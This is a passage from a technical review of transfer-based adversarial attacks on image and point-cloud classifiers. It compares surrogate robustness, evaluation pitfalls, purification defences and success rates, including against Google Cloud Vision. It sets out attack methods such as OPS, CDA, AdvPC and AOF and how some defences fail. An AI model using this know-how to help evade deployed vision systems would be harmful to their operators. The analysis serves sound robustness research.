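| Attacked from robust surrogates | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Robust surrogates transferred better to both kinds of victim, by 35 percentage points for robust victims but only 6 for standard ones. The robust version of each surrogate transferred better than the standard version in all 32 pairings with robust victims and in 27 of 32 with standard victims. Four of the five exceptions involved closely related designs, such as DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201.

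Attacks from robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of victim by about the same amount, 51 percentage points for robust victims and 52 for standard ones. Robust victims lost a larger share of their clean accuracy, 80% compared with 66%. The researchers emphasise that robust networks are most vulnerable to each other, but part of that impression comes from the robust victims' lower accuracy on clean images.

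To explain the results, Awad and colleagues inspected which pixels most influenced the networks. A robust DenseNet-121 responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version responded more to feather texture and background. They infer that robust networks share features that correspond to visible parts of objects, though a few example images cannot establish this.

### Robustness among defended models

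In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on 181 models. Most of the defended models were adversarially trained or otherwise hardened. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, the same as those used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models.

In an experiment whose result seems to contradict Awad and colleagues, 68 defended CIFAR-10 models were ranked by their accuracy under AutoAttack with full access. One model was picked at random from each tenth of the ranking and used to attack all the other defended CIFAR-10 models. Depending on the attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

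Each correlation is based on only ten surrogates, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The test also included no standard surrogates or victims, so it measured only whether more robustness helps once both networks are defended. Awad and colleagues asked a different question, whether a robust surrogate is better than a standard one.

Fenaux and colleagues also studied this question, using the least robust, the median and the most robust defended models as surrogates. The table shows the victims' average error rates (%) over the nine attacks.

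| Victims | No attack | Standard surrogates | Three defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 6.0 | 77.4 | 20.7–28.2 |
| Defended, CIFAR-10 | 12.3 | 14.8 | 19.4–21.3 |
| Standard, ImageNet | 24.2 | 57.4 | 29.6–32.4 |
| Defended, ImageNet | 28.3 | 30.0 | 31.8–32.7 |

Against defended victims, all three defended surrogates beat the standard ones on average, as in the experiment by Awad and colleagues. The disagreement is over standard victims, against which the defended surrogates did much worse. The choice of surrogate affects how dangerous transfer attacks appear. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from standard surrogates added 4.6 percentage points to the defended victims' error rate, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.2.

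An attacker would therefore like to know whether the victim is defended, and the researchers used game theory to estimate how much knowing this would help. In their model, the defender chooses a standard or a defended victim, and the attacker chooses an attack and a type of surrogate. If the defender reveals the choice, the expected error rate rises by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Secrecy helps so little because a defended victim is usually the better choice, and the attacker can guess that. Where the defender's best strategy is to sometimes use a standard victim, an important reason is that the standard victim is more accurate on clean images.

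### The same surrogate with and without its robustness

Djilani and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because their single-surrogate attacks used the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2, in a standard and a robust version. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, switching to robust surrogates lowered the average success rate against a standard ResNet-50 by about 35 percentage points and raised the average against four robust victims by about 6 points.

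These averages cover eleven attacks, two of which also query the victim. Without those two, switching to a robust surrogate still lowers the success rate against ResNet-50, from 54.4% to 20.9%, and raises the average against the robust victims, from 1.3% to 7.7%.

LGV collects surrogates by training a network further at a high learning rate. Unlike the other attacks, it lost little against ResNet-50 and gained little against robust victims when it started from the robust network. The table compares its success rates with those of momentum and of Ghost Networks, an attack that randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections. Swin-L is a highly robust transformer.

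| Attack | ResNet-50, standard surrogate | ResNet-50, robust surrogate | Swin-L, standard surrogate | Swin-L, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 51.6 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| Ghost Networks | 49.4 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| LGV | 87.4 | 81.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The researchers suspected that LGV's extra training had removed the surrogate's robustness, and checked this with AutoAttack. LGV's copies classified none of the attacked images correctly, while the Ghost copies classified 51.5% correctly. The robust surrogate therefore acted like a standard one after further training had made it fragile, which is good evidence that robustness, or something lost with it, causes the difference. Fenaux and colleagues saw the same exception on CIFAR-10. With the most robust surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of standard victims to 95.5%, while no other attack raised it above 33%.

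### How far the conflict dissolves

The next table compares the results. The last two columns give the change in the attack's effect, in percentage points, when a robust surrogate replaces a standard one. The effect is the targeted success rate against convolutional victims for Springer and colleagues, and the rate at which the attack causes errors or changes the label for the others.

| Study and dataset | Surrogate's robustness | Attack budget | Standard victims | Robust victims |
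|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, ImageNet | Trained at length 0.1 | 16/255 | +29 | No figure |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | Trained at 2/255 | 16/255 | +6 | +35 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ranked at 8/255 | 8/255 | −49 to −57 | +5 to +6 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | Ranked at 4/255 | 4/255 | −25 to −28 | +2 to +3 |
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet | Ranked at 4/255 | 4/255 | −35 | +6 |

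The studies do not conflict on the average effect when the victim is robust. Springer and colleagues also found that targeted attacks on robust victims succeeded more often as the surrogate became more robust, although they reported this only in a graph.

Against standard victims, the sign changes with the degree of robustness. The training budgets are easier to compare when converted to lengths. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length 3.0, and changing every value by 4/255 gives 6.1. The surrogates of Awad and colleagues are therefore closer to the length-3 network of Springer and colleagues than to the slightly robust one at 0.1. (The two kinds of limit allow different perturbations, so the conversion is only rough.)

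The similarity test of Springer and colleagues fits this ordering. At length 3, the robust surrogate shared more of its responses with eight of the twelve victims than a standard surrogate did. At length 5, it did so with only one of the eight convolutional victims, but still with all four transformers. A small advantage at 2/255 and a disadvantage for networks built to withstand 4/255 would continue that trend.

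The attack's budget also matters. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* shows the budget's effect on ImageNette with the training method held fixed. The results are average untargeted success rates against four standard victims, as percentages.

| Attack budget | Standard surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.3 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| 8/255 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 31.1 |
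| 16/255 | 59.1 | 97.1 | 38.0 |

A robust surrogate that barely helps at 4/255 can thus help greatly at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding gains were only 1.8, 5.8 and 3.0 points, partly because standard surrogates already succeeded more than 90% of the time at the largest budget. The best training budget also varied with both the dataset and the attack budget.

Awad and colleagues used different surrogates, budgets and attacks from the two benchmark studies, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the surrogates and how much from the budget. Running MIG from the 2/255 surrogates at a budget of 4/255 would help to separate these effects.

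### Which explanation predicts the pattern

The simplest version of the shared-features view does not predict the peak. If attacks transfer to standard victims because all standard networks use the same fragile features, any training that makes the surrogate ignore those features should reduce transfer. Springer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that standard networks share only some of their fragile features. Their account then predicts both the peak and the advantage of robust surrogates against robust victims, but it does not predict how much robustness is best or explain why the attack budget should matter.

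Gradient alignment alone also fails to predict the peak. The alignment formula implies that transfer to standard victims should fall as soon as adversarial training begins to reduce the cosine, but transfer rises at first. The overfitting view explains this rise, since a many-step attack is less likely to overfit to the peculiarities of a smoother surrogate. However, that view alone would predict that transfer keeps improving as surrogates get smoother, whereas highly robust surrogates transfer poorly.

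Smoothness and alignment together predict most of the pattern, including the peak. They suggest why the budget matters. The further an attack moves from the clean image, the more a sharply curved surrogate can steer it in the wrong direction, so smoothness should help more at larger budgets. This explanation also fits the results for robust victims. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that robust victims were better aligned with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when their architectures were very different.

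This combination is compatible with the features account, because networks that rely on the same features should tend to have similar gradients. It is less clear how the storage view would explain the peak. Gorton and Lewis found less superposition in robust networks. That could explain why attacks built on robust networks seldom fool standard victims, but not why a little adversarial training makes a surrogate's attacks more successful. None of these experiments measured superposition in slightly robust surrogates.

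## How much transfer survives small budgets, robust victims and fair tests

Transfer attacks can look like a serious or minor threat, depending on the test. Djilani and colleagues argue that most published tests are too easy because they allow large perturbations and use small, undefended networks as victims. Zhao and colleagues, however, used transfer attacks to fool a commercial service and several published defences.

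### A small budget and a robust victim

Djilani and colleagues set the budget at 4/255, a quarter of the usual 16/255. They ran nine transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using a standard WideResNet-50-2 to compute the perturbations, and tested the resulting images on two victims, a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. They counted a success whenever the attack changed the victim's label. The table gives the success rates of six of the attacks, as percentages, with results at 16/255 for comparison.

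| Attack | Standard victim, 4/255 | Robust victim, 4/255 | Standard victim, 16/255 | Robust victim, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.8 | 1.5 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| DI | 71.3 | 1.9 | 94.6 | 12.1 |
| Variance tuning | 66.8 | 1.7 | 94.8 | 12.7 |
| Ghost Networks | 64.5 | 1.7 | 94.4 | 11.3 |
| LGV | 90.1 | 1.3 | 99.7 | 15.2 |
| One perturbation for all images | 8.9 | 1.0 | 70.8 | 9.9 |

At 4/255, eight of the nine attacks changed the standard network's label on 44% to 90% of the images, but none reached 3% on the robust network. (Another table in the paper gives 2.9% for LGV instead of 1.3%.) *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a July 2026 study, supports this result with newer attacks. It ran seven attacks on a standard ResNet-50 at the same budget, including OPS, the strongest method in the February 2026 benchmark. The resulting images fooled a robust ResNet-50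 only 0.4% to 2.2% of the time.

With full access to the robust network, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of the images at 4/255. Adversarial examples therefore exist within the budget for almost half the images, but the transfer attacks fail to find them. An attacker who can query the victim does better without any surrogate. The Square attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that lower the victim's score for the right label, succeeded 16.1% of the time with up to 1,000 queries per image.

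Djilani and colleagues found that running the momentum attack for five times as many steps at 16/255 raised its success on the robust network only from 10.5% to 12.7%. They also tested four larger networks built with adversarial training, heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining. Ten transfer attacks succeeded on these networks 0.2% to 1.1% of the time at 4/255 and at most 7.5% of the time at 16/255. AutoAttack succeeded 26% to 28% of the time at 4/255.

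A defence that does well against white-box attacks usually does well against transfer too. One clear exception was the network ranked second against AutoAttack, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and a standard one. The momentum attack fooled it 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a similarly ranked network without a standard component and 1.7% for the much weaker robust ResNet-50. The researchers suspect that the standard component makes the mixture vulnerable to attacks from standard surrogates.

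The attacks with high success rates against the standard ResNet-50 used a closely related surrogate. But in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD images made on ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, and two transformers only 2.8% of the time on average. Even OPS reached only 14.3%. An undefended victim may therefore be fairly safe from small perturbations if it differs enough from the attacker's surrogate.

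### What a large budget measures

At 16/255, the same OPS attack fooled those three networks 71.9% of the time. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that such figures can overstate transfer, because a large perturbation may damage the picture in a way that makes every network do worse, even if the networks share no particular weaknesses. The table shows how much average success rates on the three victims depend on the budget and the attacker's goal. All the attacks use a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

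| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

Much of the success at 16/255 disappears under stricter conditions, but this doesn't prove that the attacks worked by damaging the pictures. If two networks' gradients are only weakly aligned, the alignment formula implies that a shared weakness could have no visible effect at 4/255 but a strong effect at 16/255. Targeted tests can also miss shared weaknesses, since two networks may both misclassify an image but choose different wrong labels.

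The PGD row is the best evidence against the damage explanation. PGD had the same limit on each colour value as OPS but fooled the victims only 6.2% of the time, so a change of up to 16/255 is not enough by itself to make these networks fail. OPS may still produce patterns that obscure the object more than PGD's do. Adding each perturbation to a different photograph could test this. If it worked just as well there, it would be damaging pictures in general (or acting as a universal attack) rather than exploiting a weakness specific to the original image.

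PGD images made on a robust Swin-B at 16/255 fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time. The researchers present this as a result inflated by a test that is too permissive, but it could equally mean that the robust surrogate found better directions, as other experiments with robust surrogates suggest.

### Images that the victim already gets wrong

A much simpler error can make a harmless attack look powerful. Suppose a victim mislabels 220 of 1,000 clean images. An attack makes it mislabel 40 of the 780 images it had labeled correctly. Of the 220 it had mislabeled, it now labels 10 correctly by accident and gives 30 a different wrong label. Researchers could report three different success rates for this attack.

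| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label after the attack | (220 − 10 + 40) / 1,000 | 25.0% |
| Any change of label | (40 + 10 + 30) / 1,000 | 8.0% |
| A new mistake on an image the victim had right | 40 / 780 | 5.1% |

The first rate is almost entirely the victim's ordinary error rate, which is 22% without an attack. Including ordinary errors matters little for an accurate standard network, but it distorts the results for robust victims most, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Djilani and colleagues avoid the problem by counting changes of label. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids it by discarding images that any of the networks mislabels, but the remaining images are probably easier than average and may lie further from the decision boundaries.

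Zhao and colleagues selected 5,000 images that several standard convolutional networks labelled correctly, but did not require the defended networks to label them correctly. One adversarially trained victim mislabelled 22.2% of the images before any attack. Its error rate was slightly lower under PGD (22.1%) and an attack called GAP (21.7%). DI's apparent success rate of 22.9% was less than one point above the clean error rate. The large exception was an attack computed on a robust surrogate, which raised the error rate to 62.0%.

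Adding up errors this way also hides differences between attacks. CDA, which trains a separate network to generate perturbations, added about four points to the same victim's clean error, while PGD added nothing. Yet their scores look similar, at 26.0% and 22.1%.

The same problem probably affects the February 2026 benchmark. Wang and colleagues count any wrong label as a success but do not report how often their adversarially trained victim mislabels clean images, so the exact effect of the attacks on it is unknown. The scores suggest that its clean error is high. No untargeted attack scores below 38.4% on this network, and nearly all score at most 51%. I-FGSM, momentum and variance tuning score 39.7%, 40.6% and 41.9% on it, although they range from 36.5% to 70.8% on VGG-16. All but one of the targeted attacks produce the chosen label at most 0.3% of the time, as one would expect if most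 of the errors counted as untargeted successes were mistakes that the network already made.

If the clean error is a little under 40%, plain attacks barely raise it. Any change of this size, even random noise, may also cause some of the errors. Testing the network on clean and noisy versions of the 1,000 images would show whether either is true.

A second defended victim in the benchmark shows a similar pattern. It uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label. I-FGSM scores 26.2% on it and the momentum attack 27.4%. Together, the two defended victims contribute 5.5 points to I-FGSM's average of 21.7% over the 12 victims, so as much as a quarter of that average may not come from transfer.

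Clean errors cannot explain every result on the adversarially trained network, where OPS scores 60.9% and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking, scores 70.8%. The best recent attacks therefore seem to transfer to a robust victim at 16/255, although OPS almost always failed against the robust ResNet-50 at 4/255. The targeted OPS result needs checking because the attack produces the chosen label 45.2% of the time on the robust network but only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16, while almost every other targeted attack fails completely on the robust network.

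### Fair comparisons between attacks

Even when the counting is sound, an attack can look better than its rivals because it used more computation. Zhao and colleagues found that papers introducing new attacks often averaged gradients over many altered copies of the image for the new attack but used only one copy for DI.

Giving two attacks the same number of copies can reverse their ranking. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for DI with one copy and 76.5% for DI with 20. The next table compares DI with four later attacks, all using five copies and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. TI shifts the image, SI rescales its colour values, and Admix blends in small amounts of other images.

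| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| TI | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 |
| Variance tuning | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| SI | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 |
| Admix | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 |

DI comes first on all four victims, though its one-point lead over variance tuning on ViT could be due to chance. The four rivals date from 2019 to 2021, so this comparison doesn't show whether later attacks improve on DI. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS transfers far better than DI, but it is unclear how much of that lead would remain with equal computation. Wang and colleagues point out that many recent attacks gain strength by computing gradients on extra copies, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use.

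Wang and colleagues also warn that several studies test images that no attacker could send, because their colour values have not been rounded to whole numbers. Saving an image rounds each value by up to half a unit on the 0–255 scale. That is an eighth of a 4/255 budget but only a thirty-second of a 16/255 budget, so skipping the rounding matters more when the budget is small. They recommend saving the images as ordinary files before testing them.

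The choice of surrogates can also bias a comparison. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) examined hybrid attacks, which combine several surrogates and then refine the perturbation with a few queries to the victim. They tested these attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using different combinations of surrogates and victims, including robust victims, and compared them with simpler attacks that send no queries. They concluded that earlier evaluations had been too optimistic, because the hybrid attacks did not generalize well to the harder settings and the queries brought little or no benefit.

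In the experiments of Djilani and colleagues, querying the target did not guarantee a higher success rate. At a budget of 4/255, BASES, which uses queries to adjust the weights of ten surrogates, changed the standard ResNet-50's label 81.1% of the time. LGV, which sends no queries and starts from a single trained network, succeeded 90.1% of the time. The two attacks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the value of the queries.

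### Visibility under the same budget

Two attacks can obey the same budget and look very different, because the budget does not limit how many colour values change by the full amount. Zhao and colleagues measured this difference with several standard image metrics, including peak signal-to-noise ratio and LPIPS. The first converts to a typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value. LPIPS compares two images through a neural network's internal features and is meant to reflect what people notice, with higher values meaning a more visible change. The FIA attack disrupts features in the surrogate's middle layers.

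| Attack | Typical change per value (0–255 scale) | LPIPS | Success on VGG-19 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.175 | 72.7 |
| DI | 10.2 | 0.176 | 99.1 |
| FIA | 12.0 | 0.225 | 97.1 |
| Momentum | 14.6 | 0.290 | 78.1 |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.337 | 99.2 |

Almost all of the 23 transfer attacks were more visible than PGD on all five metrics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current attacks sacrifice stealth for transfer, which casts doubt on the improvement reported for some of them. Momentum gained only 5 points over PGD on VGG-19 while making the typical change almost 50% larger. But DI gained 26 points with practically no increase in visibility, so better transfer does not always require a more obvious perturbation.

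Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples also compared 3,000 pairs of attacked images. They rated images from generative attacks such as CDA the worst in quality, which agreed with the metrics. But all the pairs came from ten original photographs, and people who did not expect an attack might notice less.

A perturbation can also reveal which method produced it. A ResNet-18 trained to recognise 24 attacks, including PGD, from the altered images identified the right one 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. The victim models' mistakes are another clue, because they labelled almost all the CDA images "harp". An operator might notice so many "harp" labels even if each altered photograph looked harmless.

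### Defences against transfer

Some defences try to clean the image before the classifier sees it. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. In the original paper's tests, it gave better white-box robustness than adversarial training. NRP uses a network trained to remove perturbations. PubDef instead trains the classifier on attacks from 24 public models, because an attacker without access to the victim is likely to use a public model as the surrogate.

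Zhao and colleagues tested all three at 16/255 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives error rates in percent, with and without an attack. RFA is the attack that uses a robust surrogate.

| Attack | NRP | DiffPure | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| PGD | 78.9 | 13.1 | 48.7 |
| DI | 81.4 | 16.1 | 85.5 |
| CDA | 3.9 | 62.0 | 98.1 |
| RFA | 21.0 | 69.4 | 62.7 |

DiffPure stopped most PGD and DI attacks but failed against CDA and RFA. NRP did the reverse, and with it the classifier was even more accurate on CDA images than on clean ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the kind of perturbation each defence had learned to remove. PGD's perturbations are fine-grained, like the noise that DiffPure adds and removes, while CDA's form larger, smoother patterns, like those used to train NRP. A defence tested only against PGD-like attacks could therefore appear much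 safer than it is.

PubDef misclassified 4.6% of the clean images, compared with 22.2% for the adversarially trained network on the same images. But DI fooled PubDef 85.5% of the time, and CDA did so almost every time. Zhao and colleagues ran these attacks at 16/255, while PubDef's designers tested it at 4/255, so the results do not refute the designers' claims. The results do suggest that training against public surrogates offers little protection once the perturbation is much larger than planned.

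Simpler preprocessing hardly helped. PGD still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time when the defender reduced the number of colour levels, replaced some pixels, or randomly resized and padded the image. Since PGD fooled an undefended DenseNet-121 only 79.6% of the time, the classifier behind the preprocessing was probably the surrogate itself. If so, the test shows that the preprocessing is weak but gives little evidence about transfer to a different network.

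DiffPure is also vulnerable at small budgets. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested eight purifiers at 4/255, including blurring, JPEG compression and five defences based on diffusion models. An ordinary PGD attack on the classifier alone fooled the system protected by DiffPure only 6.0% of the time. The paper then computed PGD through a simpler diffusion purifier that removes noise in three steps, and averaged the gradient over five random runs. The resulting images fooled the system with DiffPure 63.6% of the time, and the average over all eight purifiers was 79.5%.

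The attacker in this test had an important advantage, because every purifier fed the same ResNet-50 and the attacker knew its weights. Only the purifier was unfamiliar. The researchers reply that a shared classifier is not enough for the attack to work. With blurring as the surrogate purifier, the attack fooled the system with DiffPure less than 8% of the time. This shows that the choice of purifier matters, but the attack may still need a shared classifier. A test with a different classifier behind each purifier would show how much of the 79.5% remains in a pure transfer attack.

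In the study, adversarial examples rarely transferred between adversarially trained classifiers, despite the subtitle's warning that one breach exposes the whole family of defences. At 4/255, PGD attacks between four robust networks with different architectures succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, while white-box attacks on the same networks succeeded 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. OPS did about as well as PGD, at 5.9%, even though it is far stronger between standard networks.

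There is some evidence that these robust networks share weaknesses. The researchers marked each colour value in an image according to whether raising it would increase the loss, decrease it or have almost no effect. The resulting maps were similar for pairs of robust networks but nearly unrelated for pairs of standard ones. A private robust classifier may therefore be easier to attack if the attacker has a public robust model, but at a success rate of about 6%, most attacks on robust classifiers still fail.

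### Google Cloud Vision

The most realistic test for an attacker is a commercial system whose training data and architecture are unknown. Zhao and colleagues sent Google Cloud Vision 100 images from each attack, with a budget of 16/255. PGD changed the service's top label 55% of the time, momentum 61%, DI 65% and CDA 86%. The best attack was GAPF, a generative method like CDA, at 94%. With 100 images, the margin of error is about 10 points at the lower rates, so chance could explain DI's lead over PGD but not GAPF's.

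These rates are high for attacks computed without using the victim model. Harm is hard to estimate from them, though, because the researchers counted any new top label as a success. The service's label set differs from ImageNet's, and an image can have several correct labels, so a change from "dog" to "pet" would count as much as a change from "dog" to "harp". Liu and colleagues judged Clarifai's labels by eye, which is slower but closer to measuring what an attacker cares about.

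The perturbations tested on Google's service were four times as large as those tested on the robust ResNet-50, and nothing is known about the service's defences. Neither the 55% to 94% on the service nor the 1% to 3% on the ResNet-50 therefore measures how dangerous transfer is in general. Testing the service on the same images at 4/255 would show how much of the difference comes from the budget, and testing it with random noise of equal size would show how often the top label changes without an attack.

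## How often point cloud attacks transfer

Some of the lowest transfer rates are between classifiers of 3D shapes. A lidar or depth camera records a shape as a point cloud, an unordered set of points with x, y and z coordinates, and the classifier names the object. Attacks that fool one classifier every time have often fooled another on fewer than one object in ten, although newer attacks transfer much more often.

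Most experiments use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from the surface of each object. ScanObjectNN is harder because its objects, about 15,000 in 15 categories, were scanned in real rooms, with noise, background clutter and hidden parts.

Four networks appear in many of the studies:

- PointNet passes every point through the same small network and keeps only the largest value of each feature over all the points.
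- PointNet++ applies this procedure to small regions of the object and then combines the regions.
- DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours, computes features from the linked pairs, and chooses new neighbours in each layer.
- PCT, a point transformer, combines information from all the points, as a vision transformer does with image patches.

### Moving, adding and removing points

An attacker can move points by following the gradient of the loss with respect to their coordinates, much as an image attacker changes colour values. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker can also add points, usually by placing new ones on top of existing ones and then moving them using the gradient. A third option is to remove the points that matter most to the classification.

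In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) used three measures of how much a point cloud was changed. In the formulas for these measures, x is a point in the original cloud and x′ is a point in the altered one.

L2 = √( sum over all points of |xᵢ′ − xᵢ|² )

Chamfer = average over x′ of [ min over x of |x′ − x|² ]

Hausdorff = max over x′ of [ min over x of |x′ − x|² ]

Computing L2 requires matching each altered point to the original point it came from, so L2 cannot be used when an attack adds points. The other two measures compare each altered point with the nearest original point. The next table compares two hypothetical attacks on a cloud of 1,024 points, assuming that the original point nearest to each moved point is always its own old position.

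| Measure | Every point moves by 0.01 | One point moves by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Chamfer | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Hausdorff | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

The L2 and Chamfer distances are nearly the same for the two attacks, but the Hausdorff distance is 900 times as large for the attack that leaves a single point floating in space. Definitions also vary between papers. For example, *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) does not square the Chamfer distances and adds them up in both directions, from the altered cloud to the original and back.

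Most later studies also limit how far any coordinate may move, using a budget ε of 0.18 or 0.45. If the object fits in a ball of radius 1, as in the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, 0.18 is 9% of the ball's diameter. For comparison, the common image budget of 16/255 is 6.3% of the colour range.

### The first transfer rates

The point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, which later papers call 3D-Adv, picks a wrong label t and minimises

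f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the whole clouds and D is the L2 distance between them. The term f is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the score for t, or zero once t has the highest score. The attack tries ten values of λ and keeps the smallest change that works. It is therefore a minimum-distortion attack, and such attacks also transfer poorly between image classifiers.

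The researchers took 250 ModelNet40 objects from the ten largest categories and tried to make PointNet misclassify each one as each of the other nine, for a total of 2,250 attacks. Shifting points succeeded every time, with an average L2 distance of 0.30, equivalent to moving every point by about 0.009. Adding scattered points also succeeded every time, whether the attack limited the Hausdorff or the Chamfer distance.

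They also tried adding a few compact shapes. To place them, the attack finds the points that matter most to PointNet's output in several objects of the target category, groups them into clusters, and adjusts the clusters' positions and shapes. Three clusters of 32 points each succeeded 99.3% of the time, and a single cluster 78.8%. Three miniature aeroplanes of 64 points each succeeded 97.3% of the time.

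The researchers then tested the altered clouds on four other networks and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Attack | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet trained on randomly altered data | PointNet with a different random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted points | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Added points, Hausdorff | 8.9 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Added points, Chamfer | 3.6 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
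| Three clusters | 8.9 | 16.9 | 46.5 | 48.3 |
| Three aeroplanes | 9.6 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 39.2 |

Most surprisingly, shifted points rarely fooled even a second PointNet that differed only in its starting weights (last column). In the LGV experiments on images, by contrast, an ordinary attack on one ResNet-50 fooled a separately trained one 45.3% of the time. The clusters fooled the second PointNet at about that rate, so two PointNets can share weaknesses, but the small shifts seldom exploit them. The clusters, which average 0.18 across, are also much easier to see than the shifted points.

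Xiang and colleagues do not say whether they counted objects the victims mislabelled without an attack. The 1.9% on DGCNN suggests they did not, because later studies found that DGCNN mislabels 6% to 9% of unaltered ModelNet40 objects. Xiang and colleagues also found that the victims hardly ever gave the label the attacker had chosen.

In a separate experiment, they tested whether attacks on an image network transfer to PointNet. They used FGSM to attack LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits. They then converted the attacked images to pure black and white and sampled 256 points from each digit for PointNet to classify. When the attack could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, LeNet's accuracy was 18.7% on the attacked images and 86.2% on their black-and-white versions. PointNet's accuracy on the sampled points was 96.8%. Most of the protection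 therefore came from the conversion rather than from PointNet.

### Three attacks designed to transfer

Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, raised transfer with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a point cloud and then rebuilds it. Because it has learned what ordinary objects look like, it tends to remove unnatural details. Their attack looks for the cloud x′ within the budget that minimises

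0.75 · f(x′) + 0.25 · f(G(x′))

where f is low when the surrogate is wrong and G(x′) is the rebuilt cloud. The perturbation must therefore fool the surrogate both before and after rebuilding, which favours changes that look like real variation between objects. With PointNet as the surrogate and ε = 0.18, AdvPC fooled DGCNN 22.4% of the time, compared with 6.8% for 3D-Adv.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, introduced AOF, which changes the broad shape of the object and leaves fine detail alone. It works as follows:

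1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, with a larger weight for closer pairs.
2. Use these links to break the shape into 1,024 patterns, ordered from those that vary slowly across the surface to those that change sharply between neighbours. (Mathematically, they are the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the weights.)
3. Keep the first 100 patterns as the low-frequency part of the shape.
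4. Adjust only the low-frequency part of the perturbation, so that the surrogate mislabels both the full cloud and its low-frequency version.

The first 100 patterns contain most of the information the networks need to label objects. From these patterns alone, PointNet labelled 96.5% of the training objects correctly and DGCNN 88.5%. When the researchers varied the number of patterns, the attack transferred worst with all 1,024. AOF's perturbations tend to bend the object slightly, whereas earlier attacks often left stray points around it.

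PF-Attack randomly splits a perturbation into smaller ones and uses them to guide the search, so that success depends less on one exact combination of point movements. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, list its transfer success rates from PointNet at ε = 0.18 as 61.5% on a version of PointNet++ and 24.8% on DGCNN, compared with 27.6% and 22.4% for AdvPC.

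### Whether the rates include ordinary errors

Ordinary classification errors distort these transfer rates more than they distort the rates for accurate image classifiers, because these rates are so low. Hamdi and colleagues counted every wrong label as a success, but DGCNN mislabelled 6.3% of the objects even when they were unaltered. 3D-Adv's rate of 6.8% is therefore practically no transfer, and AdvPC's rate was about 16 percentage points above DGCNN's ordinary error rate.

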